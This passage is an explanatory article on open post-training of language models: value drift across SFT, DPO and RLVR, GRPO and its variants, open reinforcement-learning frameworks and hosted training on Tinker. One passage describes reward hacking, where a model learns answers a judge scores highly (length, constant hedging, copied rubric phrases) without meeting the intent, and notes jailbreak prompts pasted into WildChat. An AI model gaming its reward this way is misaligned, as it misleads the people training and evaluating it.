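# Open Post-Training Recipes and Reinforcement Learning Tools: Can Outside Groups Train Reasoning Models to Their Own Values?

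## What post-training does and what an open recipe contains

A large language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. Post-training is all the later training, which shapes how the model answers, reasons and behaves. In its November 2024 announcement *Tülu 3 opens language model post-training up to more tasks*, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) explained that a base model has no safety measures and follows instructions badly. Ai2 complained that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each built elaborate post-training processes, but users could see neither the data nor the recipes.

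Ai2, the Swiss Apertus project, Nous Research and others now publish most or all of what post-training requires, so a university or a small company can attempt its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) reports that Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, with 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training, not counting the research that came before. Most outsiders would rather start from an existing base model and do only the post-training themselves.

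### One prompt through the stages

"Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is the running example of Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, who put 550 such questions, on eleven topics, to models at many points during post-training. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort every answer into support, neutral or oppose. A model's "value" on a topic $T$ is then the average of those stances:

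$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,], \quad s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}$$

Here $x$ is a question on the topic and $y$ is an answer from the model $\theta$. This is a narrow definition of values, since it includes which side an answer takes but not the reasons. But values defined this way can be tracked from one checkpoint to the next, and when two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand, they agreed with 92% of them.

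The base model continues the question with plausible text, which might be an opinion column or three more questions, rather than really answering it. Bhatia and colleagues had to append the word "Response:" to get something like a reply, and the reply in their illustration is neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. Training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the example answer $y$ given the prompt $x$. The model learns to answer prompts at this stage, and apparently picks up most of its opinions too. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small base model from Meta's Llama 3 family on two popular datasets. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, the neutral share of the model's answers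 on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training steps. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the neutral share barely changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15.

Nobody had chosen either outcome. According to Bhatia and colleagues, the first probably occurred because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral, refusal-style answers and the new model copied that tendency along with the prose. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher model.

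Preference training then shows the model two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method most relevant here, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on a standard preference dataset changed the model's stances only slightly. On immigration, DPO lowered the neutral share by 0.12 and raised the opposing share by nearly as much. They attribute the weak effect to the dataset's pairs, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same side, so the model gets no signal about which side to favor. When they built pairs that differed in stance, preference training could reshape the model's values. The size of the effect also depends on the algorithm. With the standard dataset, SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, compared with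 0.38 from SFT.

The last kind of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before its answer, gets much of its training this way, although SFT on worked examples normally teaches it the format first. The immigration question has no answer key for a program to check against, so any change in how the model answers it is a side effect of training on other problems. Ettinger and colleagues also include general chat in their reinforcement learning, where the reward has to come from another source.

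Opinion questions can also be given an answer key, however. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built training sets with one group's share of the answers ranging from none to all. They trained three base models with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled answer against the other answers to the same prompt. On questions that the training data covered, every sequence left the models leaning further toward one group than their data did. The two sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated the lean least. When the models reasoned before answering, most of the exaggeration disappeared, but they still leaned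 roughly in proportion to the data.

### Where values enter

A value specification is a written statement of how a model should behave and what it should weigh: a charter, a constitution, a scoring rubric. Most of the decisions that shape a model's values never appear in such a document. They are choices about data, and the pipeline of Apertus 1.5 is a good place to see them, because Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, document each one. (They run reinforcement learning before preference training, where Ai2 does the reverse. The order is not settled.)

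The text data alone contains about 3.7 million example answers, of which 88, or roughly one in 42,000, are questions and answers about the project's charter. Other parts of the data probably contain far more of the moral content. For example, the team took nearly 14,000 safety examples from NVIDIA, found that the answers refused harmless requests and sometimes complied with dangerous ones, and had another model rewrite them. This required someone to decide what counts as refusing too much. The reasoning examples are also partly distilled, with traces from Kimi, Qwen, Gemma and MiniMax models.

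Preference labels can bring another company's model into the recipe. For the larger of the two Apertus models, the team collected answers from 24 models and had a large Qwen model from Alibaba score them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. In a later round for both Apertus models, the team used a smaller Qwen judge and kept only the helpfulness score because the four scores were correlated. That simplification was sensible, but it meant that an Alibaba model's helpfulness scores determined which answers the Swiss models were trained to prefer in that round.

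The reward in the reinforcement learning stage seems less value-laden by comparison. It covers 349,300 prompts in mathematics, code, formatting constraints, puzzles, tables, images and a few law exam questions, and it rewards competence, since almost all of it depends on whether the output passes a check. Values return at the end, when a judge model takes the charter, the project's published statement of principles, and an answer from the smaller Apertus model, and generates feedback on how the answer could follow the charter more closely.

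The choice of prompts is easy to overlook. For that final stage, Xu and colleagues compared four sets and kept 8,354 prompts about safety, because these aligned the model best. This stage trains the model to follow its charter only on the prompts chosen, so if none of them are about immigration, the model's stance on it will come from the earlier stages or from whatever carries over from other topics.

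### Open-weight and fully open releases

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if its makers release nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. Xu and colleagues divide full openness into five parts: weights, data, code, recipes and values. They consider a model's values open if the principles behind its behaviour are set out in public documents rather than internal policy.

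The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue supported by the Dutch Research Council, grades models criterion by criterion. It shows a wide gap between the two kinds of release in its entries for *DeepSeek R1* (the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025), the first version of *Apertus*, and *Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Code* (an experimental Ai2 model).

| | DeepSeek R1 | Apertus 1.0 | Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Code |
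|---|---|---|---|
| Base model data | Undocumented, apart from a claimed total of 14.8 trillion tokens | Public | Public |
| Post-training data | Undocumented, apart from a claimed 1.5 million examples | Public | Public |
| Weights, base and final | Public | Public | Public |
| Training code | None in the repository | Public | Public |
| Licence | MIT, plus a separate model licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

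None of the index's criteria cover values, so a model could meet them all even if nobody had written down what values it should have.

"Open data" does not always mean the full dataset. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, separates four things a developer might disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. The index accepts any one of them, but a list of sources is not much use to somebody who wants to train a model. Blankvoort also insists that every stage of a model's development counts. Ai2 published all its post-training data for Tülu 3, but the index lists Meta's Llama 3.1 as the base model for both Tülu 3 and Nous Research's DeepHermes. According to the index, very little of Llama is open except the weights.

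### What weights alone allow

A group that has a model's weights can keep training it with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. These methods need the current weights and some new data, but not the data used in earlier training. An open-weight model is therefore enough for realignment, which means retraining an existing model to follow a different value specification.

How well a group can realign somebody else's model may depend on the model's existing leanings. Liu and colleagues gave eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B political leanings of different strengths and then tried to even them out. Another round of SFT on roughly balanced data worked from every starting point. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had begun, and the strongly partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle. A group can measure a model's lean by asking it questions,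 but it cannot find out where the lean came from because the data needed to trace it is missing. Even the cleaner experiments have this problem. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining may already have instilled values, and they leave that for later work.

The same gap undermines claims about reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments in RLVR had all started from open-weight models with undisclosed training data. If that data contained the test questions, reinforcement learning can appear to teach mathematics when it only brings out what the model had memorised, and meaningless rewards can raise scores about as much as correct ones. They built their RL-Zero models partly to remove this doubt, starting from a base model with public training data and checking the reinforcement learning problems for overlap with it. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open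 LLM Renaissance* calls weights a "shallow snapshot" of training, and the European Open Source AI Index rated DeepSeek's models too closed for serious auditing.

### Three senses of "reproduce"

Claims that someone has reproduced a reasoning model can mean quite different things.

The most literal way to use an open recipe is to rerun it with the same data, code and settings to get approximately the same model. Only a fully open release permits this. The Apertus team had an unplanned, small-scale test of it when their computing cluster automatically deleted parts of their processed training text mid-project. They could regenerate every dataset because they had kept the preparation scripts.

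A group can also try to reach the same scores with its own data. This is the remaining option for a model like R1, whose paper describes techniques but leaves out the data. If the group succeeded, it would show that the method works for others, but it would find out little about what the original model had learned and nothing about whose opinions that model had picked up.

Matching the current frontier means being as good as the best model from any laboratory at the time. Ettinger and colleagues do not claim this for Olmo 3. They compare it with open models of similar size and say that it comes close to Qwen 3 32B. Ai2 was less careful in its Tülu 3 announcement. It offered the code and details needed to replicate its own results, but it also told readers that anyone could now post-train a model as good as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Evidence that outsiders can replicate Ai2's results does not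 show that they can match the frontier.

People who work on open models draw different conclusions from this. Ai2 holds that a complete public recipe is enough, since anyone with the data, code and settings can change whatever they dislike. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes models, would let each user set the values. The Apertus project thinks a community should publish its values and then train on them. Others expect open recipes to keep trailing the large laboratories whatever values go into them. Xu and colleagues partly share this worry, conceding that fully open models still lag behind open-weight ones.

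## How reinforcement learning for reasoning works and the open software that runs it

Groups that disagree about whose values a model should follow train their reasoning models in much the same way. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced seven open-source reinforcement learning frameworks through their commit histories, and all seven offer group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It adapts an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate. *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 reinforcement learning libraries by the model-sharing company Hugging Face,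 estimates that removing the second network saves about half of the memory on the training GPUs, which matters a good deal to a group that has to rent them.

### One training step

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. A checking program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer $i$ in the group of $G$ answers:

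$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Each of the two correct answers gets about +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones gets about −0.58. Because correct answers are rare on this problem, training reinforces each one more strongly than it discourages each wrong one.

Every token in an answer gets the advantage of the whole answer, so if a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, the update makes those steps more likely too. DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, but that requires another model that can evaluate steps.

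The trainer then changes the model's weights to increase this quantity:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives to token $t$ divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token in a correct answer once that probability has risen by 20%. The clip only matters when the trainer makes several updates from the same batch. DeepSeek made one update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 and the clip had no effect.

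The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek set the term's weight, $\beta$, to 0.04. Many developers have since dropped the term. TRL, Hugging Face's framework, sets $\beta$ to zero by default, and Pan found that four of 13 technical reports on large open-weight models removed the penalty. Dropping it may well be sensible for mathematics, but if a group has just used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model a particular way of answering, the penalty is the only term in the objective that keeps the model close to it.

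### When all the answers agree

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the rewards on that question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how the update depends on the split. When $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, and before any clipping or penalty, the update for the question is

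$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average changes to the weights that would make the correct and the incorrect answers more likely. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.43 for two correct answers in eight, 0.5 for an even split and zero for a unanimous group.

Unanimous groups are common. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick used the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics dataset, to estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Larger groups help but require more compute. To get 95% of the signal that unlimited sampling would give, a trainer needs 11 answers to a problem that the model solves half the time and 69 to one that it solves 5% of the time.

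This puts a group with a weak base model at a disadvantage, because its model will fail all eight attempts on more of the problems. The group can't just reuse the problem set from a stronger model's recipe and has to look for problems its own model sometimes solves.

### Repairs to the algorithm

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and its academic partners, handles unanimous groups through dynamic sampling. The trainer samples more questions than it needs and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, until it has a full batch of mixed groups. This keeps the number of useful questions per update constant, but it doesn't make hard questions more informative, and generating the discarded answers takes extra compute.

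DAPO also uses clip-higher, which raises the upper clipping limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. With a symmetric limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% gets no further push above 1.2%, while a token at 50% can rise to 60%. Unusual steps in an argument start out improbable, so the symmetric limit holds them back most, and over time the model's answers lose variety, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the same problem as too little exploration.

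The objective above also causes a problem with length, because it averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the answers. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalized ten times as much as each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens, so wrong answers can grow longer as training goes on. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally, and adds a penalty for answers that run too long. Dr. GRPO, another variant, drops the division by each answer's length.

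Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. Its developers objected that the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. All else being equal, a question with one correct answer in eight gets an update about two-thirds as large as an evenly split question does under GRPO, but less than half as large under Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick calculated that on Big-Math, the division raises the share of the training signal that goes to the easiest and hardest questions from 13.9% to 24.7%.

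I would hesitate to call that a fault, though.

 

In Bay and Yearick's training run, GRPO improved performance on the hardest questions, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The run used 6,000 simulated questions, each with one adjustable parameter, instead of a language model, so it mainly illustrates the formula and doesn't settle which method works better for language models.

Leave-one-out baselines fix a smaller problem in GRPO, which compares each answer with an average that includes the answer itself. This slightly shrinks the answer's advantage. The leave-one-out method compares each answer with the average of the other seven, giving an advantage of +0.86 for a correct answer and −0.29 for a wrong one. These are the Dr. GRPO figures multiplied by 8/7. With a fixed group size, a developer could get the same effect by adjusting the learning rate.

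Very few such repairs make it into the software. Pan counted 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general method for this kind of training, and 37 of those methods had reached at least one of the seven frameworks. Clip-higher is in all seven, and dynamic sampling and Dr. GRPO are in six each. Developers don't necessarily use every method a framework offers, but the repairs they mention in the 13 reports on large open-weight models are mostly ones that six or seven of the frameworks offer. Outsiders don't seem to be missing an algorithm, at least not one that the makers of large open-weight models have written about.

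### When the reward is an opinion

GRPO can train a model using any numerical score assigned to its answers, so it doesn't require an answer key. DeepSeek's first version took its scores from a trained reward model. Developers can therefore use a value specification directly in reinforcement learning by scoring answers against it.

A group might want its model to answer the previous section's question, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", by setting out the strongest considerations on each side without steering the reader. It could write this into a rubric and have a judge model score eight answers from 0 to 10. If two answers get a 6, four get a 7 and two get an 8, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0 and +1.41. The update then proceeds as it did for the mathematics problem.

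A one-point difference in a judge's score now moves the model almost as much as the difference between a right and a wrong solution. Even a much smaller difference can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels out the size of the gap. If seven answers score 7.0 and one scores 7.1, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct solution out of eight, though the extra tenth of a point may be noise. Under Dr. GRPO the same answer gets about +0.09, so dropping the division seems much more important for judge scores than for mathematics. Dynamic sampling helps little here, since it removes groups in which the rewards are identical, and scores on a fine enough scale will nearly always differ.

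Noise in the judge's scores averages out over many questions, but bias does not, and more samples only make its effect clearer. Suppose the judge takes a point off any answer that supports closing the border, although the rubric has no such rule. If two of eight otherwise equal answers support closing it, they get −1.73 each and the other six get +0.58. These are the figures from the mathematics example with the signs reversed, so the model learns the judge's political bias by the same procedure, and as strongly, as it learns to get sums right.

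Another risk is reward hacking, where the model learns to produce answers that score well without doing what the group wanted. A program that compares a final number with the right one leaves fairly little room for this. But a judge that gives high scores for balance might also give them for long answers, constant hedging or phrases copied from the rubric, and training will reinforce whichever of these raises the score. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may be inadequate once the policy has changed. DeepSeek therefore kept retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of older data. A group with a fixed judge and a fixed rubric lacks this safeguard, so someone has to keep reading the answers.

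If a rubric has several criteria, such as honesty and courtesy, and the judge adds up the scores, a truthful but rude answer can get the same total as a polite falsehood, and the update then treats them alike. Pan lists a method called GDPO, available in verl, TRL and NeMo RL, as a remedy for "multi-reward collapse". The judge can also write feedback instead of giving a score, as Xu and colleagues had it do in the charter stage for the smaller Apertus model.

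### What the software has to do

A reinforcement learning framework connects several programs. The trainer holds the model's weights, computes the objective and updates the weights. A rollout engine, usually vLLM or SGLang, generates the answers, because software built for serving models does this much faster than a trainer can. A reward function or environment server scores the answers and, for longer tasks, runs any tools the model calls. After each update, the framework copies the new weights from the trainer to the rollout engine, a step called weight synchronization.

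A group with its own values mostly needs to change the reward function and the prompts. In TRL, the developer supplies one or more functions that score each answer, and one of them could call a judge model. SkyRL has a separate library for building environments. Prime Intellect's prime-rl works with environments from the company's verifiers library, and Nous Research's Atropos runs the components as separate web services, so they can be written in any language. Some tools cover only part of the job. *How to read an RL framework without believing its README* (2026) points out that OpenEnv, for instance, connects the components but requires the developer to supply an environment and a trainer.

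Generating answers takes most of the time in a training step. Hugging Face estimated the generation time for a step with 64 questions and eight answers to each. If the answers are 2,000 tokens long and the model has 7 billion parameters, a single H100 GPU needs about three minutes. With 32,000-token answers and a 32-billion-parameter model, it needs about 3.7 hours, and eight GPUs would need about 28 minutes. In a synchronous framework, the trainer waits until the slowest answer in the batch is finished.

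Asynchronous frameworks put generation and training on separate GPUs and let both run continuously. *MOLT* (2026), which presents one such framework, reports that asynchronous training was 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training. As a result of running both at once, some answers come from an older version of the model than the one in training. A framework can discard answers that are too old, limit how many batches may wait in the queue, or reweight old answers by their probability under the current model, usually with a cap on the weight. Many frameworks combine these methods.

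Even with identical weights, the rollout engine and the trainer can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch is one of the problems that users name most often. Pan went through 7,075 issues and discussions on the seven frameworks and found 48 that reported a training failure. In 23 of these, the run had collapsed or diverged and the user named no cause. In 12, the user named the mismatch. No user mentioned sparse rewards, the failure that the largest number of papers in Pan's collection address. Public complaints are a limited sample, but they suggest that a small group is more likely to lose weeks to unexplained failures than to the lack of a better algorithm.

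Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) eases several of these problems. The developer freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, less than 1% of the total. Copying all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model to the rollout engine takes about 100 to 500 milliseconds by the usual method, according to Hugging Face. A typical LoRA adapter is about 50 megabytes and takes under a millisecond to copy.

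### The open frameworks in late 2026

The table combines Pan's October 2026 snapshot with Hugging Face's March 2026 survey for Atropos. A dash in the last column means none of the 13 reports Pan read names the framework.

| Framework | Maintainer | GitHub stars | Latest activity | Associated large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | ByteDance | 23,926 | 16 October 2026 | – |
| TRL | Hugging Face | 19,551 | 16 October 2026 | – |
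| OpenRLHF | No company | 10,097 | 17 September 2026 | – |
| slime | THUDM, a group at Tsinghua University | 8,686 | 17 October 2026 | GLM-4.5, 355 billion parameters |
| Open Instruct | Ai2 | 3,901 | 17 October 2026 | Olmo 3, 32 billion |
| SkyRL | NovaSky-AI | 2,434 | 16 October 2026 | – |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | 2,175 | 19 October 2026 | – |
| NeMo RL | NVIDIA | 2,074 | 17 October 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion |
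| Atropos | Nous Research | 878 (March) | In the March 2026 survey | – |
| RL360 | Institute of Foundation Models | – | Released November 2026 | K2-Horizon, up to 375 billion |

RL360 is the newest of these tools. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, released it together with the training data, logs and checkpoints of their models. Among the other tools with a dated commit, only OpenRLHF had gone a month without a new commit. OpenRLHF is still a reasonable place to start. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it to researchers who want to try out methods without building the infrastructure themselves.

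The large runs show that the open code can handle very large models when the people who know it best run it, but not whether a university could do the same. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra either wrote the frameworks they used or have close ties to them. Ant Group trained two models with a trillion parameters each on its own framework, AReaL. Seven of the 13 reports describe in-house systems.

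The choice of framework also limits which models a group can realign. Many of the strongest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. Training them efficiently means placing different experts on different GPUs. In March 2026, Hugging Face found that verl, slime, NeMo RL and prime-rl did this correctly. Open Instruct could load such models, but it gathered every expert for every pass, so it lost the efficiency gain. LoRA support was most complete in verl. SkyRL, prime-rl and Atropos also supported it, slime did not, and Open Instruct offered it only outside reinforcement learning. TRL's standard GRPO trainer was still synchronous at that point, and Hugging Face had begun work on an asynchronous one.

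A group that needs an unusual feature probably shouldn't wait for a framework's maintainers to add it. Pan examined 28 pull requests (proposed code changes) for methods that no framework had adopted, and 17 were still open after a median of 196 days. verl is relatively open to newcomers, who submitted 26 of the 27 pull requests that brought recent methods into it. Anyone can also copy the code and change it, as the Apertus team did with verl. Xu and colleagues published their modified version under a permissive licence along with the rest of their code.

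### Hosted training: Tinker and Inkling

Users of this software have to find their own GPUs. Thinking Machines, an American company founded in 2025, rents out the software and GPUs together as a service called Tinker, which InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) covered at its launch. The user writes a training script that runs on an ordinary laptop, and the company's servers do the heavy computation.

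Thinking Machines' *What is Tinker?* lists the service's few basic commands. To train on the immigration rubric, a script would call `sample()` to get eight answers, send them to a judge of the group's choosing and compute the advantages itself. It would then call `forward_backward()` to work out how the weights should change and `optim_step()` to change them. Thinking Machines distributes the model over GPUs and recovers from hardware failures. The group controls the data, the reward, the loss function and the evaluation, which are nearly all the parts that a value specification would affect.

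The saving is largest for models that a small group could never host. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists fine-tuning among the intended uses, and says the weights are available under the Apache 2.0 licence. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives the memory needed to run the model in its 16-bit form as 2 terabytes. Just loading it would therefore take 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and training would take more. A small group can instead fine-tune it from a laptop through Tinker.

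Thinking Machines concedes that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", in a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. It recommends Inkling as a base for customization. The company has a financial interest in that recommendation because its revenue comes from Tinker rather than from the model, according to Fortune (2026).

A group using Tinker can start only from the models on Tinker's list, though these range from 1 billion to more than a trillion parameters, and it can train only LoRA adapters. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially in reinforcement learning, but this is the vendor's view of its own product. Changing the model's architecture is also harder. Netflix said it built its own framework partly because it needed custom output layers and nonstandard vocabularies,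 in a statement reproduced in sysdesign-wiki's *Tinker (Thinking Machines)*. A group that wants a chat model to follow its charter will rarely need either, but it may be more concerned that all its prompts and answers pass through another company's servers.

Hosted training also doesn't reveal what data the model was originally trained on. Inkling's training data disclosure, quoted by Willison, lists only public internet content, public repositories and some third-party datasets. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) adds that the final training phase used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A group that trains its own values into Inkling is adding them to whatever the model already learned from these sources.

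Leaving Tinker is fairly easy in principle. Users can download their trained weights and run them elsewhere. Within days of Tinker's launch, SkyRL's developers released software that accepts the same commands on a group's own hardware, and Twinkle's *Tinker Client* documents another server that accepts them. A group can therefore keep using its Tinker training scripts if the company raises prices or changes its terms, provided the group can find enough GPUs.

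## The view that a complete public recipe is enough: Ai2's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Ai2 uses the term "model flow" for every dataset, script and checkpoint in a model's development, from the first pretraining text to the last step of reinforcement learning. When Ettinger and colleagues announced Olmo 3 in November 2025, they argued that a finished model is only a snapshot of this process, and that many worthwhile changes have to be made well before it ends. In their technical report, they promise "infinite customization through intervention at any stage" to anyone who has the whole flow.

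Part of this view is hard to dispute. A group that dislikes how Olmo answers the immigration question can search the training data for similar questions, see where the answers came from and replace them. Nobody outside DeepSeek can do that with R1. But on this view, such access is also enough for a group with other values and an ordinary budget to get the model it wants. Whether that is true depends on how the stages of the recipe affect one another, and Ai2's own figures provide good evidence about that.

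### Tülu 3, a public recipe on Meta's base model

The recipe began a year before Olmo 3. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose training data is secret, and released everything they added. When they checked ChatBot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, none of the top 50 models had public post-training data.

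Their pool held 23.3 million prompts, 22 million of them from one mathematics dataset, and they used 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They reviewed the public datasets by hand and excluded ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who shared the conversations had never agreed to their use in training. To fill gaps, they had GPT-4o write new problems from the viewpoint of different personas, such as a machine learning researcher, taken from a collection of about 250,000. The personas varied the instructions, since a model that writes thousands of problems from similar instructions tends to repeat itself.

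Ai2 also removed prompts that overlapped with its tests. It dropped a training example if the example contained at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test question. In the GPT-4 part of WildChat, the collection of real conversations, 5.4% of the examples overlapped with the safety tests, presumably because users had pasted well-known jailbreak prompts into the chatbot. If those examples had stayed in, the model could have learned to refuse the test questions in particular.

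For direct preference optimization (DPO), Lambert and colleagues sampled answers from their own SFT model and from other models, and a judge model compared them to produce 354,192 preference pairs. The model's own answers, called on-policy data, are useful because the rejected ones are mistakes it really makes, whereas another model's bad answer may be one it would never give. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name this paper introduced. It rewarded the model for correct mathematics and for following instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

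On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.5 after SFT, 42.0 after DPO and 43.7 after RLVR. On IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, it scored 72.8, 81.1 and 82.4. DPO produced most of the gain after SFT on both benchmarks. But the average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost about six points over the same stages. Lambert and colleagues had included nearly 111,000 safety prompts in the SFT data, about 12% of the total, and the later stages undid part of their effect.

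In January 2025 the team applied the recipe to the largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes to surpass the performance of DeepSeek* (2025) describes the run, which needed 256 GPUs at once. Sixteen held a copy of the model that generated answers, and the other 240 did the training. Each round took about 550 seconds to generate answers, 25 to copy the new weights across and 1,500 to train. The communication software between GPUs sometimes timed out, so engineers had to watch the run and step in. The team could do little tuning of the settings, and it estimated expected rewards with a separate network of only 8 billion parameters to save computation. The released model is the last checkpoint saved before the team reached its compute limit, and its MATH score had not yet levelled off.

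RLVR helped more at this size, raising the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3 after DPO had lowered it. Most of the lead over DeepSeek V3 claimed in the title comes from the safety tests. The Tülu model averaged 80.7 against 75.9 with those tests included, and 80.0 against 79.0 without them. Ai2 acknowledges that the safety tests widen the lead.

### Olmo 3: teaching by example

For Olmo 3, Ai2 trained its own base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so it no longer depended on Meta. It post-trained them into Think, which reasons at length, and Instruct, which answers directly. Ai2 calls the data for all the post-training stages Dolci.

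Dolci Think SFT contains about 2.25 million examples for the 32-billion-parameter model. Each has a prompt, a long reasoning trace and an answer. Other open reasoning models generated almost all of the traces. A third of the examples are mathematics problems from OpenThoughts3, a public collection with up to 16 different solutions per problem. The Ai2 team checked code by running it, checked instruction-following answers with small programs, and discarded the failures.

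Other filters had less to do with correctness. Ettinger and colleagues removed traces that named other AI developers, since a model trained on those may misidentify its developer. They also removed traces that had too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Most filters removed about 1% of a dataset or less, but one step removed 48% of a new batch of WildChat conversations. For chat data, that step drops material already tagged as unsafe, though some of the 48% may have been irrelevant requests. A group with different ideas about what is unsafe might care more about this filtering script than about any data Ai2 added.

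To choose the data mixture, the team trained a series of models, each on 100,000 basic reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 from one other category. They kept some of every dataset they tested because nearly all of them helped on at least one benchmark. For the final 32-billion-parameter SFT model, they averaged the weights of two runs with different learning rates. They also chose between candidates using "vibe tests", in which they asked the model a series of questions and judged its behavior themselves. Another group can rerun the training script, but it will have to make these judgments itself.

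### Preference pairs with a large gap

Developers have mostly used preference training to teach a model what people like. Ettinger and colleagues used it mainly to improve reasoning. Their version of DPO depends on how far training has moved the model toward an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$m(y)=\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. As the answer becomes more likely, $m$ rises. Training then maximizes the average, over all the pairs in the preference dataset, of

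$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m(y_c)-m(y_r))\big)$$

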